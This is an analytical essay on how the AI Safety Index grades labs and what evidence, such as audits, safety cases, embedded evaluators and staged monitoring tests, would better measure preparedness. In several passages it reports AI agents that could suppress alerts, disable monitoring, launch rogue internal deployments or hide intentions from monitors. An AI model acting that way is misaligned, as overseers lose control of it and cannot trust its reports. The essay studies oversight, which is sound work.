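By a rough count, a company could satisfy 14 of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators mainly by writing, publishing or signing something. These are all four on safety frameworks, seven in Information Sharing, two on whistleblowing policies and one on existential safety strategy. If reviewers weighted the indicators in each domain equally, the 14 would make up this share of the overall score:

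(4/4 + 7/10 + 2/4 + 1/4) ÷ 6 = 41 per cent

A company with perfect documents and nothing else would score 0.41 × 4.3, or about 1.76. That is a C-, a higher grade than six of the nine companies got in Summer 2026. Real reviewers would probably give it a lower grade, since they can choose their own weights and would notice that it had done nothing else. The Future of Life Institute also warns that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

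The Future of Life Institute introduces its advice as ways for companies to improve their scores with "relatively modest effort". That is a sensible way to get a reluctant company started, and it accurately describes advice such as publishing a whistleblowing policy. But much of the Summer 2026 list would take more effort. The institute asks xAI to build a substantial safety team and OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding their safety advisers. These changes would take money or power away from the people who would have to approve them. If companies make only the changes that take modest effort, their grades will rise much faster than their preparedness.

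Direct tests of models are harder to satisfy with paperwork. Whitehead reports that Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes the company's tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. But developers can train a model to pass particular tests without making it safer in other situations, so testers would need to keep changing the tests.

### Promises that can be enforced

Published promises can still matter later, even if a company made them only to get a better grade. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework. Publication also lets outsiders notice when a company retreats from a promise. If the four companies' pause pledges had not been public, reviewers could not have criticised the companies for weakening them.

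This argument strongly supports indicators that reward specific promises, but gives little support to indicators that reward any promise, because no regulator can enforce a statement that a company takes safety seriously. Fines also give companies a reason to promise less. An index can offset that incentive, but only if the company cares more about its grade than about the legal risk.

Indices may also change companies by influencing legislation. According to Wan and colleagues, the 2023 transparency index influenced the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress. The EU now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which companies had disclosed very little about in all three editions of the index. The researchers expect this requirement to raise scores from 2026. If it does, the index will have helped, through legislation, to change companies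 that had ignored its low scores for years.

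## What evidence would measure preparedness better?

The Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 index quotes Stuart Russell's demand that AI companies prove the yearly risk of losing control is as low as one in a hundred million, and his complaint that their leaders can "neither justify nor improve" their own, much higher figures. Nobody can provide such proof today, and the reasons help show what better evidence would look like.

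### A limit on risk

A quantified risk tolerance is the highest probability of a defined harm that a company or regulator will accept. Setting one requires specifying the harm, the period and whose systems count. Russell clearly means something irreversible by "losing control", because if the term included any agent that escaped from a test, one incident like the Hugging Face attack would be as many as his limit allows in a hundred million years. If nine companies each just met his limit, their combined risk would be about nine times that limit.

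The limit is strict because the harm would be extreme. If losing control killed all eight billion people, a yearly risk of one in a hundred million would mean 80 expected deaths a year. A risk of one in ten, which Russell says some executives admit is possible, would mean 800 million.

No safety record could show that a company meets the limit. If there have been no disasters so far, the time needed to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk is below a given limit is roughly:

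years without a disaster = 3 ÷ limit

For Russell's limit, that is 300 million years, with the same system and safeguards throughout.

Reactor engineers can't wait that long either, so they estimate how often each part fails and combine the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system has a 1 in 100 chance of trying to escape control each year, that a monitor misses 1 attempt in 1,000, and that the security around the system also fails 1 time in 1,000. If the two safeguards fail independently, the yearly risk is 1 in 100 million. But if whatever defeats the monitor always defeats the security too, the risk is 1 in 100,000, a thousand times higher.

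Nobody has good figures for any of these steps in a system far more capable than today's. Independence is also harder to assume than in a reactor, because a capable AI system might search for weaknesses in its safety systems, which a reactor's parts don't do. Companies also plan to use AI to check AI. The Future of Life Institute points out that Anthropic, in its own policy, expects AI systems to do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments, so one flaw could affect both a model and the models checking it.

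There is still a good case for setting a limit on risk. How much risk is acceptable is a question of values, which a society can answer before anyone knows how to measure the risk. Once a limit exists, a company that wants to go ahead has to say how far its evidence falls short, and people who disagree about the risk have to say which step they dispute.

Companies can test some of the steps. If a monitor catches all of 3,000 realistic, independent attempts, the same formula implies that it probably misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts of that kind. A company could run such a test in weeks.

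The main objection is that companies would invent figures. An index that gave credit for any number would reward a company that claimed a one-in-a-billion risk over one that could only show a risk of one in a hundred. Graders would therefore need to assess the evidence behind each figure, and most of that evidence is inside the companies.

### Audits

An audit would help most with a company like Alder, the hypothetical developer that keeps its excellent safeguards secret. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define such an audit as a third party's rigorous verification of a company's safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would also evaluate the company's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

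The proposed access goes far beyond a survey. It includes the internal workings of models, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, minutes and other governance records, and interviews with staff. The most sensitive material might go only to a few auditors, who would read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

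- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and covers the company as a whole. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

The levels describe the quality of the evidence rather than the safety of the company. An AAL-2 audit could provide good evidence that a company is badly prepared.

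An audit could settle many questions that the Index has to leave open. For example, Z.ai says it has run a full live emergency drill, and an auditor could ask for the records and interview the participants. An auditor could also check whether Google DeepMind's late changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro were really "very minor".

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies, so they stand to gain from demand for such work. But these proposals would restrict the assessors as well as the companies.

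An audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes its model. And if auditors check only whether a company follows its own rules, as in Anthropic's yearly outside review, a company with weak rules will pass easily.

### Safety cases

A safety case addresses that last problem because the company has to argue that its safeguards are good enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

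Google DeepMind's research agenda describes two kinds of safety case for misaligned AI. In an inability case, the company argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing, and in a control case, that the company would catch the model if it tried. A control case for coding agents might depend on four claims: the monitor covers everything the agents do, it detects harmful actions, staff respond in time, and the agents can't turn the monitor off. The company would have to support each claim with evidence, and the case would fail if any of them were false.

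A safety case is much easier to criticise than a letter grade, because a reviewer who doubts that staff would respond in time can ask for the evidence on that point alone. But the reviewer needs to see the test results and logs, because a well-written argument can rest on bad data.

The biggest weakness of a safety case is that the company writes it and usually wants to reach a particular conclusion. The company can also leave out a danger nobody there has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures the company found while its staff were using a model built for long tasks. Its tests before deployment had not captured them. A safety case based on those tests would have been wrong, however carefully OpenAI had written it. To its credit, the company paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

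Errors like this also limit how low a risk any safety case can establish. Suppose a safety case concludes that the yearly risk is one in a hundred million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that its argument contains a serious mistake and the risk is really one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a hundred thousand, almost all of it from the possible mistake. A company could establish a risk as low as Russell's figure only if it were almost certain that its argument was sound.

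The most dangerous models also need a safety case before training, because one made for deployment comes too late if a model attacks another company during testing, as OpenAI's did. OpenAI came close to this in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it delayed its largest planned training run while it used smaller ones to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". To make a safety case for the run, OpenAI would have to state in advance how much evidence was enough and explain why results from small runs should hold for a much larger one.

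### Reviewers inside the companies

Anthropic already publishes risk reports that resemble safety cases, and outside reviews have found problems in them. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and questions. It also said the argument omitted the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

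The review required a limited amount of private information. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

METR then got much more access, and its later findings supported the concern about speed. From 12 August to 29 October, it studied internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion, that by October Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

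METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is some of the best evidence that public documents can mislead graders, even when they come from the company with the highest grade. Anyone judging whether Anthropic's safeguards will be ready in time needs to know how fast its models are improving.

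But readers can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious concern, because faster competitors would increase the risk. A second evaluator or a regulator could read the full version in confidence, so that the public wouldn't have to rely on one organisation's word.

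McCandlish described that study as separate from Anthropic's September commitment to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

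Anthropic's eventual terms for METR were fairly good. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in the August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

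Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is the first evaluator Anthropic has named, and its independence is more doubtful. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR, by contrast, is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models.

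OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named four assessors:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.
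- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These subjects are well chosen, and the Index's reviewers have very little evidence on any of them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will spend four months at the company and can publicly explain the limits of its work. That right is valuable because it lets readers tell whether the team found no problems or lacked the access to find them.

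But the access falls short of what Sam Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but agreed that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

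An assessor who can interview only a list of approved employees may miss unknown problems, because finding them requires talking to people whom managers wouldn't think to suggest or would prefer to keep quiet.

Even good access is of limited use without enough time and people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Another weakness is that METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect what the public believes about both.

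Using the same assessor for several companies makes its findings easier to compare. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the developer's permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become harder to shut down in the coming months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. This kind of assessment is much closer to a measure of preparedness than a count of safety papers, because it examines what could go wrong with a company's current systems and safeguards.

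### Testing the response

The most direct evidence would come from exercises that test whether a company detects and stops a failure. An outside team could stage harmless incidents inside the company, such as an agent attempting a forbidden action that has no real effect, and record whether anyone notices, how long that takes and whether the agent stops. Only a few senior people would know about the test in advance.

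CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two outside safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a pilot last summer. OpenAI says it has since fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this when the article was published. Repeating the test would be the obvious way to check.

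Exercises produce numbers that a company can't improve by rewriting a policy. But they test only the failures their designers thought of, and a company that knows an exercise is coming can put its best people on duty. They may also overstate how well a monitor would perform against a model that hides its intentions better than the test agents do.

A developer's willingness to stop is the hardest thing to test. In an exercise, leaders can halt an imaginary training run without losing anything. A real one might be worth billions of dollars, and the evidence of danger might be ambiguous. The best evidence will probably come from records of actual decisions, such as OpenAI's choice to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. An auditor could check who raised the concern, who wanted to go ahead anyway and how long the decision took.

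### What the law will supply

Companies can withdraw from any of these voluntary arrangements, including the White House accord. Four sets of rules will make some of the evidence compulsory:

| Law | What it will supply | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, reports to the state on serious incidents, and summaries for the state of risks from internal use | Since January 2026 |
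| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Reports on models for the European Commission's AI Office, which can also demand documents and evaluate models itself | Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, and incident reports to the state within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audits of large developers | From 2028 |

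Much of this will go to officials rather than the public. Graders will still benefit if officials publish summaries, or if companies make more careful claims because a regulator can check them. SB 53 also covers risks that start before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the Californian and European rules, applies in some cases to models used only within OpenAI, where the risk is that the models might get around oversight.

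The Commission's powers are the strongest. It can appoint independent experts, request access to a model and its source code, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must meet the act's duties even if they don't sign the voluntary code of practice. How much outsiders learn will depend on how often the Commission uses these powers and what it publishes.

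Illinois is the only one of the three states to require regular audits, and the first are more than a year away. How useful they are will depend on who qualifies as an auditor and whether auditors have to test safeguards or only check paperwork. A company could meet a narrow requirement with an audit at AAL-1.

OpenAI now says it wants more regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls on the company's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements, and for state legislation until Congress acts. This is a clear change from OpenAI's opposition to SB 53.

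Lawsuits could supply evidence sooner. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called one of 80 known incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law. The state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says it is being singled out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. California's claims are unproven, but if the case goes ahead, the court could order OpenAI to hand over internal documents that no evaluator has seen.

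### Reworking the indicator on internal monitoring

With such evidence, graders could use the Index's indicator on internal monitoring to score how well developers' monitoring works. The indicator now mostly rewards published plans and procedures, and reviewers can't tell how well even OpenAI's monitor works.

An audited version could ask for five results instead:

| Question | Evidence an auditor would collect |
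|---|---|
| How much agent activity does the monitor see? | Records of all agent use, compared with the monitor's logs |
| How much harmful behaviour does it catch? | The share of planted test actions that raise an alert |
| How fast does the company respond? | The time from each alert to a decision or shutdown |
| Can agents interfere with the monitor? | Results of outside attempts, and past incidents |
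| Does the company fix what it finds? | Repeat tests by the people who found the problem |

All five are things that can go wrong in practice. The Associated Press noted that, according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A plan could earn full marks under the present indicator and still have that weakness. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a response-time rule that an auditor could easily check, under which OpenAI will halt a flagged process if nobody clears the alert within 30 minutes.

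The first three results can be combined into a rough estimate:

share of harmful actions stopped = share monitored × share caught × share stopped in time

Suppose a company monitors 90 per cent of its agents' activity, catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions in the activity it monitors, and acts in time on 80 per cent of those it catches. It stops about 68 per cent of harmful actions. If it published only the 95 per cent figure, readers would think it much better protected than it is. The calculation also shows where to improve. Catching every harmful action in the monitored activity would raise the share stopped only to 72 per cent, while acting in time on every harmful action it catches would raise it to about 86 per cent.

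The results would have a margin of error. If a monitor caught 190 of 200 planted actions, its true detection rate for actions of that kind would probably be between 91 and 97 per cent. That estimate is precise enough to tell a good monitor from a poor one, but not to rank two good ones.

The auditor would have to choose the test actions, keep them secret and change them regularly, or companies would train their monitors to recognise them. The Index could publish the rates without describing the tests, so attackers would learn little. It could also print the assurance level of the evidence next to each grade. A company that refused an audit would get "not verified" instead of an F, and readers could draw their own conclusions from the refusal.

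The audit would need repeating whenever the company started using a much more capable model, because a monitor that catches 95 per cent of what today's agents attempt might catch far less from a model with information about how the monitor works. Each result should expire when the company stops using the model it covers.
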